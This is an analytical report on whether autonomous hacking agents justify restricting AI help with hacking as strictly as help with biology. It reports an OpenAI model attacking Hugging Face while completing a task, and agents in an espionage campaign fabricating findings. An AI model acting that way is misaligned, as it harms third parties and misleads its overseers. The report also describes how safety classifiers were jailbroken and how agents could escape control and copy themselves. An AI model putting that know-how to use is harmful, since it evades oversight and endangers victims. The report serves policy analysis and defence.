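# Do autonomous hacking agents justify treating AI cyber misuse like biological misuse?

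## How AI developers restrict help with hacking and with biology

AI cyber misuse means using an AI model to break into other people's computer systems or to prepare a break-in. AI biological misuse means using a model to obtain or spread a dangerous pathogen or toxin. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, count both as severe risks but have not restricted them equally. In 2025 Anthropic began to block a class of biological requests outright, but for months afterwards it had no comparable block on hacking requests.

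Commentators usually give three reasons for this leniency: hacking tools are already public, attacks need skilled people, and investigators can trace attacks. A newer argument is that none of these reasons applies to AI systems that carry out many break-ins at once, so developers should treat hacking much as they treat biology. Judging that argument requires knowing what a break-in involves, which safeguards exist, and how far developers have already moved toward treating hacking this way.

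### Intrusions and agents

An intrusion is a break-in to a computer system. *Hacking with AI*, a February 2024 report by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, condenses the fourteen steps in a standard industry catalogue into five stages. In reconnaissance, the attacker gathers information about the target, such as who works there and what software it runs. The attacker then gains access, often with a stolen password or through a software flaw. Once inside, the attacker acquires wider permissions (privilege escalation) and moves from the first machine to more valuable ones (lateral movement). In the impact stage, the attacker carries out the purpose of the break-in, such as copying files out or encrypting them for ransom. The fifth stage, evasion of defences, covers whatever the attacker does to stay hidden.

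A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about or has not yet patched, and an exploit is code that uses a flaw to break into a system.

In early 2024 DFRLab saw no evidence that language models could get through several of these stages without a person. That was before the rise of agents, which are AI models that use tools in a loop to pursue a goal they have been given. An agent runs a command, reads the result, picks the next command and repeats. Its scaffolding is the code and tools around the model that let it chain steps together and keep track of its progress. Autonomy is the share of an operation that the agent decides and carries out without a person. The operator is the person or group directing the attack, by hand or through agents. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it described them as strong at "agentic hacking", meaning that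 they could perform several parts of an attack as well as find the way in.

### The safeguards in use

The oldest safeguard is training models to refuse plainly malicious requests. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse to steal credentials. Refusals are unreliable in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders ask for the same things. The security company Irregular showed this in *Same Request, Different Outcome* with two prompts that requested identical actions and differed only in the user's claimed purpose. Three leading models refused one prompt and complied with the other.

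The second layer is classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation as it happens and stop the main model from answering when they detect a dangerous request or output. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them most clearly. Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and miss dangerous ones, and users can sometimes trick them, which the industry calls jailbreaking. Anthropic therefore sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. When a classifier blocks a request to a Fable model, a weaker model usually answers instead.

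A provider, the company that runs a model on its own servers and sells access to it, can also study past traffic for patterns of misuse and close the accounts responsible. Anthropic keeps traffic on its strongest models for 30 days by default, partly because some attacks can be detected only across many requests. The remaining two safeguards concern who gets access. Under verified access, professionals prove who they are and what work they do, and the provider loosens the blocks for them. Under limited release, the developer gives a model only to a chosen group.

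### Why biology came first

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it switched on protections that it calls AI Safety Level 3, including classifiers that blocked a narrow range of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic called the step precautionary, as it had not established that the model was dangerous. But the model's test results had risen to the point where Anthropic could no longer rule out that it would give meaningful help to a would-be weapon maker with a basic scientific education. The usual word for such help is uplift, meaning how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it.

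Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), published that September, gives two reasons for the company's particular concern about biology. The first is the severity of the consequences, since a virus, unlike most weapons, can spread far beyond its first target. The second is that materials have become less of a barrier, because DNA synthesis is cheaper, reagent kits are more standard and basic laboratory equipment is easier to get. Lack of knowledge is therefore a larger part of the remaining barrier, and a language model can supply that knowledge.

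Anthropic also had some evidence of uplift. It gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some participants had only the internet, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and the groups using Claude 4 models scored much higher and made far fewer critical mistakes. Anthropic acknowledged that a written plan is a long way from a weapon. Its 2024 laboratory pilot, with eight participants and fairly basic tasks, found no uplift, though the people without Claude also did surprisingly well.

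Anthropic restricted biological help on the basis of suggestive evidence and a very bad worst case, without waiting for proof that a model had made anyone more dangerous in a laboratory. It classed the scenario as a low-probability, high-impact risk. As of July 2025, every safety framework that leading AI developers had published mentioned biological risk. Supporters of tighter limits on AI help with hacking can fairly ask whether the same standard of evidence should apply there.

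### The more permissive treatment of hacking

In the same post, Anthropic described considerable investment in research on cyber risk and in gathering intelligence about real abuse of its products, but in 2025 it had no safeguards that blocked cyber misuse. Even Claude Opus 4.6, a much later model than Opus 4, had none, as Anthropic mentioned in June 2026. OpenAI's record is similar. It started measuring its models' hacking ability in 2023, but according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it added cyber-specific safeguards only in 2025 and began cyber-specific safety training with GPT-5.2.

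Neither company has presented the three reasons together as its case for restricting help with hacking less than help with biology. The reasons are largely a reconstruction by commentators, and developers' own statements support some better than others.

The claim that hacking tools are already public has the best support. It rests on the idea of marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow. Anthropic applies this idea directly in its July 2026 rules for Fable 5, which class finding software flaws as low-risk when other models or tools can already find them. The company aims to block only flaw-finding that other widely available models cannot match. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell just before then would have been serious,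 but the same output today would not matter because every scanner detects the flaw. OpenAI gave a related argument in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). It expected many capable models, some of them open-weight (free to download and run without the provider), to be widely available soon, so it wanted defenders to have OpenAI's models first. Both companies' statements show how they reasoned in 2026, and we can only infer from them why the companies left hacking comparatively open in 2025.

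The evidence for the claim that attacks need skilled people came mainly from outside the companies. In June 2023 DFRLab had four participants, three of whom had never written code, play practice hacking games with help from either ChatGPT or search engines and other online resources. ChatGPT helped novices produce working commands faster, but they had difficulty recognising when its answers were wrong. A test of four people with a 2023 chatbot is weak evidence about hacking in 2026. Developers have since come close to making the same point. Anthropic gives a jailbreak a lower severity score if an expert still has to sort the good outputs from the bad, because the attacker is then supplying the judgement that the model was supposed to replace. But Anthropic uses this rule to grade jailbreaks and does not offer it as a reason to restrict hacking less than biology.

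The third reason, that investigators can trace attacks, seems to be entirely a reconstruction, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives it in the posts that explain their cyber safeguards. Attribution means identifying who carried out or ordered an attack, and traceability is how far an attack leaves evidence that makes attribution possible. The closest match in the technical literature is Irregular's framework for refusal policies, which includes the likelihood of detection among the factors that determine how risky a request is. Detection is a weaker notion than traceability, because a company may notice an intrusion within the hour and never learn who was behind it.

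Developers themselves repeatedly give a fourth reason, which is dual use. A request to find the flaws in a piece of code may come from its owner or from a thief, and OpenAI observed that restrictions meant to prevent harm had long got in the way of good-faith security work. Anthropic cites the security community's long-held view that defenders gain more than attackers when people find flaws and disclose them responsibly. This argument would still hold even if agents made the other three invalid.

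Dual use cannot explain the whole gap, because biology is dual-use as well. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which require growing the pathogen they protect against. Anthropic faced the same ambiguity about intent in biology, and it launched Fable 5 with almost every biology query blocked because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. Treating the two fields differently therefore requires a further judgement, either about how bad the worst outcome is or about how much defenders would lose from restrictions.

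### Where developers draw the line

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, collected its members' thresholds for hacking in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The table paraphrases these thresholds as they stood in January 2026.

| Developer | Threshold for cyber risk |
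|---|---|
| Amazon | Material uplift, beyond public research and tools, that lets a moderately skilled person discover valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation |
| Anthropic | Ability to greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, such as new zero-day exploit chains, complex malware or extensive intrusions that are hard to detect |
| Google DeepMind | Enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
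| Meta | Any of three outcomes: automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network from start to finish; automated discovery and exploitation of critical zero-days before defenders can patch them; widespread economic damage through fraud at scale |
| Microsoft | Four levels. "High" is meaningful uplift for people of low to medium skill towards highly disruptive attacks. "Critical" is such uplift for a low-skilled person in exploiting major flaws, or new strategies for experts against hardened targets |
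| OpenAI | "High": removes existing bottlenecks to scaling, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. "Critical": builds working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems without a person, or plans and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a broad goal alone |

These definitions reflect worries that a model will let novices do what only experts could, and that it will conduct an attack from start to finish by itself. OpenAI is unusual in naming scale as what matters at the "High" level. The Frontier Model Forum also recorded issues its members had not settled. Most thresholds concern unskilled attackers, and the frameworks generally leave out the highly skilled, well-resourced groups that could do the most harm. Members had not decided how to weigh a small improvement for many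 novices against a large improvement for a single attacker.

Developers have usually still released models that crossed a threshold. OpenAI rated GPT-5.4 "High" and released it broadly with extra safeguards. It has so far been more cautious about the "Critical" level. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that Astra, then an upcoming model, might reach that level (Maundrill, 2026, *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*). It had already paused Astra workloads, pending stricter internal security, after another OpenAI model attacked the software platform Hugging Face while trying to complete a task.

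Anthropic's 2025 threshold for biology concerned people with basic scientific training. By June 2026 the company was also worried about well-resourced actors seeking help with highly risky research, and it no longer thought a narrow block was sufficient. The biosecurity group SecureBio expects lines in this field to stay blurry. Its *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that harm from biology also requires physical work, so dangerous ability is likely to appear as a spectrum of uplift, whereas experts could see the milestones in hacking years ahead.

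### How practice tightened in 2026

In February OpenAI announced a pilot, Trusted Access for Cyber. Users who verify their identity face fewer obstacles in security work, while automated monitoring checks for suspicious activity. On April 14 OpenAI said it was widening the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant trained to refuse fewer requests, and offered it first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

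Anthropic went further that month by withholding Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability. It instead gave access to a consortium of technology companies through Project Glasswing (InfoQ, *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access*, 2026). Anthropic also blocked some requests to its ordinary models. On the blog jcmunera, a security practitioner warned that Claude Opus 4.7 might refuse requests that Opus 4.6 had accepted, and said that professionals could apply to a new Cyber Verification Program.

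A public model of the same class followed in less than three months, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). On June 9 Anthropic released the same underlying model to everyone as Claude Fable 5, with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to Glasswing partners as Claude Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole range of harmful behaviour, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

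Three days later the US government imposed export controls on both forms, after Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic relied on the public-tools reason in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, objecting that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Its later tests on several weaker models confirmed this. By the time the government lifted the controls on June 30, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

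After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published rules that sort cyber requests into four groups. It blocks prohibited requests, such as those for ransomware or sabotage of power and water systems. It also blocks high-risk dual-use work, including penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses), until it can better limit access to people it trusts. Low-risk work often gets through, though the safety margin blocks much of it. Routine defence, such as patching and log analysis, is meant to be allowed. At launch, Anthropic did not grade biology requests this way and blocked nearly all of them. An update in August cut biology-related interruptions by about 85%, mainly for health and educational questions.

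Later in the year Anthropic loosened its cyber rules for the public. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that any user can now use the model to look for software flaws, but not to develop exploits for them. Research and development questions in the life sciences still go to a weaker model. In October Anthropic split its verification scheme into three tiers, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*. Defense Access is open to individuals and covers work such as incident response and malware analysis. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing and exploit development, and is limited to organisations, with up to 75 users by default. Specialized Access covers tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant. All three tiers prohibit extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data.

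A parallel scheme now serves life scientists. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists both schemes as the routes to the company's most capable model for cybersecurity and biology, which only vetted users can obtain. Anthropic therefore restricts both fields in the same way, with classifiers for the public and verification for professionals. The fields still differ in how much help an unverified user can get, but the difference is smaller than it was in 2025.

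## The argument from autonomy and scale, and what it must show

The argument from autonomy and scale holds that once agents can do an attacker's work, nothing justifies the remaining difference in treatment between cyber and biological misuse. It has five steps.

1. Developers restricted help with hacking less than help with biology for three reasons: hacking tools are already public, attacks need skilled people, and investigators can trace attacks.
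2. Each reason assumes that people do the work of an attack.
3. Agents can now do that work without people, against many organisations at once.
4. The three reasons therefore no longer hold.
5. Developers should therefore restrict help with hacking as strictly as help with biology.

It matters little that step 1 is partly a reconstruction, because a reason can be good or bad whoever first gave it.

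Step 2 is weaker than it looks, because worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next, could attack without a person at each target long before language models existed. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) cites WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread around the world in 2017 and did more than $14 billion of damage, although neither could adapt to what it found. But such a worm fails wherever the flaw it uses is missing, whereas an agent could look for another way in. Any new danger comes from combining a worm's reach with judgement about each target.

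Step 3 is the argument's central factual claim. The Frontier Model Forum holds that an operator's expertise and availability limit attacks in which AI only assists, while a fully autonomous system could work continuously and on several targets at once. It adds that attacks at such speed and scale might overwhelm human defenders. The forum makes these claims to explain why developers set thresholds for autonomy. They describe what fully autonomous systems could do if they existed, and don't establish whether today's agents fit that description.

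Step 5 does not follow from step 4 alone. Autonomous agents do not resolve the dual-use problem, and whether cyber and biological misuse should be treated alike also depends on how their worst outcomes compare.

### Three versions of the claim

Supporters of the argument may mean that agents have weakened the three reasons, that agents have removed them, or that hacking and biology are now equally dangerous. Agents have weakened the reasons if they save attackers some time or make up for some missing skill. To have removed them, agents would have to lift the human limits almost entirely, in attacks on real organisations, and for attackers who are not already among the best. Even then, hacking and biology might not be equally dangerous, because that depends on how much harm each can do.

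Writers often use evidence for the modest claim to support something close to parity. Dubber and Lazar cite AI tools or prototypes for each of the seven stages in a standard model of an attack. State hackers, for instance, have used language models to translate documents and process stolen mailboxes. That is good evidence that AI saves labour for people who still run the operation. But Dubber and Lazar conclude that military hacking agents are a credible path to catastrophe, using "catastrophe" in a sense that also covers pandemics.

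Predictions fill the gap between the two. The paper acknowledges that there is no public evidence that anyone has deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind, and that success in hacking contests does not represent real networks. It also describes the final stage, in which the attacker acts on its objective, as the weakest link. But it argues that the remaining work is mostly joining existing parts. Agents have improved a good deal since the paper appeared in June 2025, but that supports step 3 more than it supports any estimate of harm.

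Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), made a similar leap in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He started from the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and acknowledged that the economic damage was minimal. But he worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. As Sabin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, the original agents were taking part in a hacking test with their safety classifiers switched off. One episode under those conditions provides little evidence of how far the damage could grow.

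Parallel intrusions raise the number of victims, but many ordinary thefts still differ from one event that spreads out of control. The difference shrinks if an attacker can reach many victims through a shared supplier. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of Doppel, told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. Anyone arguing for parity needs a mechanism like this one and an estimate of the harm it would do.

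Biological risk is also changing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) cites tests in which agents could already handle the first steps of choosing and operating several specialised biological tools, many of them openly available. This may reduce the expertise a user needs. Agents could therefore weaken the barriers to misuse in both fields and leave the gap between them as wide as before. Amodei has written that frontier models already pose real risks to cybersecurity and that biological risks may soon follow, but the order in which the risks arrive does not settle which is worse.

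### Misuse and loss of control

Both warnings of catastrophe concern agents that have escaped human control. Dubber and Lazar fear weapons built by states. Governments have a motive to build agents that can attack power, fuel and water supplies, because the threat gives them leverage over rivals. An arms race would push them to deploy such agents before testing them properly. An agent that escaped could copy itself across many networks, and defenders would have to find every copy.

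The paper answers the objection that agents are too fragile for this by arguing that computer networks follow well-specified rules, so a hacking agent faces less ambiguity than a robot on a battlefield. It answers the objection that defenders would notice the copying by citing thieves who moved hundreds of gigabytes out of large organisations without timely detection. These replies are reasonable, but they show only that escape is possible.

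Neither warning leads naturally to stricter limits on what the public may ask a model. A provider's classifiers would not affect a military that uses its own model. Dubber and Lazar recommend keeping such agents away from proxy groups, improving detection, and maintaining manual backups for essential services. Their most relevant recommendation here is that researchers weigh the risks before releasing model weights. Amodei wants companies to slow the development of more capable models.

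Autonomous agents matter for ordinary misuse because some researchers expect them to spread. They expect the first agents able to run whole campaigns alone to cost tens of millions of dollars, which would confine them to the United States and China. Other states and organised criminals would follow as open-weight models catch up and scaffolding leaks. Within perhaps three to seven years, most technically adept people with a few thousand dollars for computing could run such an agent. Terrorist groups might then use agents to attack infrastructure or to finance physical operations. The researchers offer this timetable as an illustration, but if it is roughly right, much of the danger will come through models that no provider controls, and tighter rules on hosted models would at best delay it.

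*The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) collects several security practitioners' objections to the more dramatic warnings. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne takes the recent incidents seriously but thinks people are using them as an excuse for doomsday arguments. Matt Hartman, a former official at the US cybersecurity agency, said that companies can monitor their agents, limit their permissions and detect unusual behaviour, though these measures reduce the agents' capability and speed.

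Matt Tait, who once worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, thinks there is no chance that Anthropic's best models will copy themselves into the wild, because the machines that can run them are essentially all in data centres. Dubber and Lazar disagree. They admit that running a model across scattered machines would be slow and difficult, but they regard the difficulty as an engineering problem.

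Most of these replies do not refute the misuse argument. Hartman's controls are ones that a company applies to its own agents, and a criminal has no reason to apply them. An objection from Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, does apply to misuse. Martin argued that Amodei's warning was not credible because it did not explain how the botnet would break in, persist, or escape law enforcement. Anyone who claims that agents let one criminal attack on an enormous scale must answer the same questions.

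### Four questions for each reason

Step 4 covers three separate reasons, and agents might invalidate one without affecting another. For each reason, the table lists the claim, the human limit it relied on, what agents would have to do in real attacks to remove that limit, and what evidence would show that they do.

| Reason | What it claimed | Human limit | What agents would have to do | Evidence that would show it |
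|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tools are public | A model adds little to what an attacker can download | Someone must spend time fitting the tools to each target | Do that fitting for many targets at once | Operators with agents break into many more organisations than similar operators with public tools |
| Attacks need skilled people | Few people can carry out a serious intrusion | Expertise is scarce and slow to acquire | Supply the judgement as well as the commands | People without relevant training complete intrusions into defended networks |
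| Investigators can trace attacks | The risk of identification deters attackers | People leave habits, mistakes and payments behind | Leave fewer links to the person giving the orders | Investigators identify operators less often, or more slowly, than in comparable attacks without agents |

Whether public tools still justify leniency depends on which tools a model is compared with. Agents can be public too. If a free agent gives attackers the same results as a restricted one, a single company's restrictions change little, and the old reason for leniency applies again. Sabin reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, has seen attackers switch to open models after running into Claude's safeguards. A fair test therefore compares a model with the best free agents as well as with older hacking software. The Frontier Model Forum similarly advises developers to check whether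 a model performs the hard parts of an attack significantly better than other available resources.

The scale of an attack is poor evidence about the skill it required, because an agent can help an expert break into thirty organisations instead of one without making a novice any more capable. To show that skill matters less, researchers need to know who the operators were, which arrests sometimes reveal. Controlled trials that give some novices an agent and others only a search engine can also help, although they cannot reproduce an attack on a company that is defending itself.

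Traceability depends least on whether a human or an agent carries out the attack. Even an operator who never types a command has to obtain computing power and, in a ransom case, collect the money. The evidence is also hard to interpret, because investigators who cannot identify an attacker may not know whether an agent took part.

Using agents also creates new constraints for attackers. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Sabin that traditional botnets cost little to keep running because they use hijacked devices, while a swarm of agents needs models and computing power. An attacker who no longer needs skilled staff may still need a budget or an account that a provider can close.

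### Common mistakes in reading the evidence

Laboratory tests differ from real attacks, though people often treat their results as equivalent. In a typical hacking contest, the tester tells the model exactly what to find, whereas a real attacker has to work out what is worth finding. Simulated networks are more realistic but may have no defenders. Published solutions may also be in a model's training data, and developers equip their models with different tools, which makes scores hard to compare. The Frontier Model Forum describes all these problems and says it is still unclear which combination of evidence would establish that a model has crossed a threshold. Laboratory tests can still help rule out capabilities, because a well-equipped agent that fails on an undefended network is unlikely to succeed on a defended one.

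Mostly automated hacking still needs a human, so it is another mistake to treat it as fully autonomous. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, agents did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. Suppose that the operator's time is the only limit on the number of intrusions, and that agents take over a share *a* of the time each one needs. The operator can then run 1/(1 − *a*) times as many, which is 5 times as many at 80%, 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. These increases are large, but the operator's time stops being a limit only at 100%. The share of actions that agents perform may also differ from the share of time they save, since a person may spend hours on one decision about what to steal while agents run thousands of commands.

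Even an agent that needs no help during an attack may be carrying out somebody's instructions. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, reports sceptics' point that so-called rogue agents were pursuing goals people had set. One sceptic, the computing professor Vishal Misra, blamed lax security in the test environments. A person may therefore still be responsible for an attack that an agent carries out autonomously, which matters when the question is whether investigators can find that person.

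Readers can also easily overgeneralise from cases that a provider published because they were striking. Sabin noted that researchers at Google and Anthropic described several new groups using swarms of agents in a single week of September 2026. Such reports can establish that an attack happened, but not how common such attacks are, because they leave out the many attempts in which AI was of little use. They also leave out attacks that the provider missed or that ran on someone else's model. Published cases may therefore exaggerate the autonomy of a typical attack and understate how many attackers use agents. Providers could partly correct this by publishing figures for every account they close over hacking, including how much of the work the agents did.

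## Checking how many intrusions one operator can run at once

Worms could already reach many victims, so the premise about scale depends on whether agents can also tailor their attacks to many victims at once. Attackers used to do this one victim at a time.

### Attacks that already scaled

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, a 2010 paper by Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, distinguishes scalable attacks, which cost almost the same however many people they reach, from targeted attacks, which need fresh effort for each victim. Herley wanted to explain why only a small fraction of internet users seemed to come to harm each year, although many of them neglected basic precautions. He argued that targeted attackers reach far fewer victims than spammers do, so they have to choose victims worth much more than average, and there are few of those.

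In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) later expressed the distinction as a rule about cost. Let C(N) be the cost of attacking N targets. In a scalable attack, C(2N) is far below 2 × C(N), so doubling the number of targets adds little to the cost. In any other attack, C(N) grows in proportion to N. Spam and worms are scalable. Attacks that require a person to work on each target are not, and attacks that draw on knowledge of the victim usually are not. Ordinary users see scalable attacks every day, but Herley pointed out that most types of attack do not scale.

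Criminals also scanned the internet for unpatched machines long before they had language models. A scanner can find ten thousand machines with the same flaw, but someone then has to work out what each machine is connected to and whether anything on it is worth stealing. Supporters of the argument believe agents can now do that work.

Even if agents can carry out tailored attacks, those attacks do not become scalable in Herley's strict sense. Each target still uses model time, so the total cost rises with the number of targets. Agents lower the cost per target and replace hours of human work with computing. The number of intrusions one operator can run at once therefore depends mainly on how much human time each target still needs.

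### How far one person's time stretches

Automating 80–90% of the work would let one operator run five to ten times as many intrusions. For illustration, if an intrusion took 40 hours by hand, an operator working 160 hours a month could complete four. With 80% of the work automated, each would take 8 hours of the operator's time, and the operator could complete 20 a month. With 90% automated, the operator could complete 40.

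Another method is to count the operator's decisions. Suppose agents do everything except approve their own actions, each target needs four to six approvals, and each approval takes the operator 20 minutes. Each target then takes 80 to 120 minutes, so one person can supervise 80 to 120 targets in a 160-hour month.

The inputs to this second estimate come from an espionage campaign (GTG-1002) that Anthropic detected in September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives two examples of how agents and people divided the work. In one, agents spent one to four hours finding and testing a way in, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the break-in. In the other, agents spent two to six hours going through a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes deciding what to steal. Twenty minutes per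 decision is therefore at the slow end of the reported range.

The figure of four to six decisions is less certain. It appears only in the accompanying blog post, where Anthropic estimated "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". The full report sometimes uses "campaign" for the whole operation against about thirty organisations, but elsewhere the word seems to mean the attack on a single organisation, as when operators begin a campaign by entering a target. The estimate could refer to either. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Claude AI Used by Chinese-Back Hackers in Spy Campaign* (2025) applies it to "each hack".

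That is probably right, because the full report describes separate human approvals for starting an active break-in, for using stolen credentials to go further, and for deciding what data to take. Even three or four successful intrusions would need more than six such approvals in total. But Anthropic has not said so explicitly. If four to six decisions covered all thirty targets, the same calculation would give one person 2,400 to 3,600 targets a month.

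Even on the per-target reading, the decision count gives a much higher number than the labour share does, because it leaves out most of an operator's work. The operator also has to choose targets, build and repair the scaffolding, use the stolen data, and check the agents' claims. In GTG-1002, the model often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting credentials that did not work. If agents sent two false leads per target and each took 20 minutes to dismiss, the range would fall from 80–120 targets to 60–80. With agents as reliable as those in GTG-1002, one operator could probably handle some tens of targets a month.

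An operator could also stop approving each step and let the agents continue on their own. The share of the work that humans do in a real operation partly reflects how much control the operator wants, so it does not directly measure what agents can do alone. A spy who fears discovery has good reason to check each step, while a thief with two hundred other targets may not care if some attempts fail.

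### What operators have managed so far

Most of the detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic's investigations of its own customers. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and describes them as the company's most notable cases rather than typical ones. The table compares three of them with GTG-1002.

| Case | Operator | Organisations attacked | Time | Outcome |
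|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Chinese state-sponsored group | About 30 | Detected in mid-September 2025 | A handful entered |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | One software provider, then about 200 of its customers through it | About 34 hours for one bulk theft of login tokens | Customer data taken; over 2,100 token sets from more than 40 corporate tenants |
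| GTG-50020 | Russian-speaking, financially motivated actor | About 30 AI companies | About four days | Main goal failed; number entered not published |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking activist | 42 | About a month | At least 14 entered |

The GTG-1002 campaign shows that agents can run intrusions in parallel, but not that one operator can manage them alone. Anthropic described a well-resourced, professionally coordinated group and did not publish its size, so we can't tell how many targets each person handled. It also did not give an exact number of successful intrusions. It estimated from the volume, tempo and pattern of requests that AI did 80–90% of the work, but did not publish the calculation.

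Some security specialists doubted the account when it appeared, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its post to say that the agents had made thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second, rather than thousands per second. Most importantly, the account lacks a comparison with a skilled team using ordinary tools, which might also have broken into a handful of thirty organisations, though presumably with more staff or more time.

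The numbers in GTG-50014 are larger, but they don't measure how many intrusions one operator ran at once. One affiliate broke into a company that sells software as an online service and used that access to extract data belonging to about 200 of the company's customers. The affiliate then copied a store of login tokens, which keep users signed in, covering more than 40 corporate tenants (separate business accounts on a shared cloud service). Agents did nearly all of the work, but the 200 customers lost their data through one break-in, so they should be counted as victims of a single intrusion. The tokens could have allowed many more break-ins, though each would have needed some additional work.

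A single breach of a shared supplier can harm hundreds of organisations, so an operator does not need to run hundreds of intrusions to do widespread damage. That helps the argument, but the damage spreads because companies share software, and a human team that broke into the same supplier could have reached the same customers. Agents seem to have contributed speed. In another of the group's intrusions, the attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

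GTG-50020 is closer to the kind of attack Herley thought uneconomic. The actor found one method that worked against an AI company and repeated it against about thirty others, with small changes for each. If the actor was one person working eight-hour days, they spent about an hour on each company. The campaign was more flexible than a worm but much less varied than thirty independent intrusions. The actor's stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, and more than a dozen different attempts to get it failed.

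GTG-50029 is the best check on the arithmetic because Anthropic attributes the whole campaign to one activist. The activist tracked 42 organisations, mainly European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and broke into at least a third of them. The campaign ran for about a month on stolen access keys. Its 42 targets are close to the 40 a month that the first calculation gives for 90% automation, and well below the ceiling of 80 to 120. The match with 40 depends on a made-up figure of 40 hours per manual intrusion. Nothing suggests the activist was working at full capacity, and building a searchable database of stolen personal records took up some of the time.

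These cases show that one person can attack dozens of organisations within weeks, but they do not yet show one person breaking separately into hundreds. They also do not support the assumption that more autonomy means more harm. Anthropic found that a human had directed every step in several of the most serious compromises.

If many operators had become able to run five or ten times as many intrusions at once, the total number of attacks should have risen too. For much of 2026, officials did not see such a rise. Alexander Martin reported in September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that a comparable rise in attacks had not appeared. His *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that officials still had not observed one in early November.

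Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving agents. The agency said AI had increased the speed, scale and persistence of attacks and lowered their cost. Martin gives no figures for the rise, and some of it could be attacks that criminals would otherwise have carried out without AI. Still, a rise fits the claim that agents increase each operator's output, and the timing suggests that the effect is recent.

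### What agents can do on simulated networks

Field cases show what attackers did with the models they had, which were often months behind the best. None of the misuse in Anthropic's 2026 cyber cases involved its strongest models. Tests on simulated networks, called cyber ranges, show earlier what agents might do without human help.

The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, found in February 2026 that agents were still unreliable over long attack sequences. This is partly because each additional step adds another chance to fail. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and one failure ends the attempt, an agent completes a 32-step attack only 19% of the time. Real attacks don't follow this formula exactly because agents can retry and take detours, but small gains in reliability at each step greatly increase the chance of completing a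 long attack.

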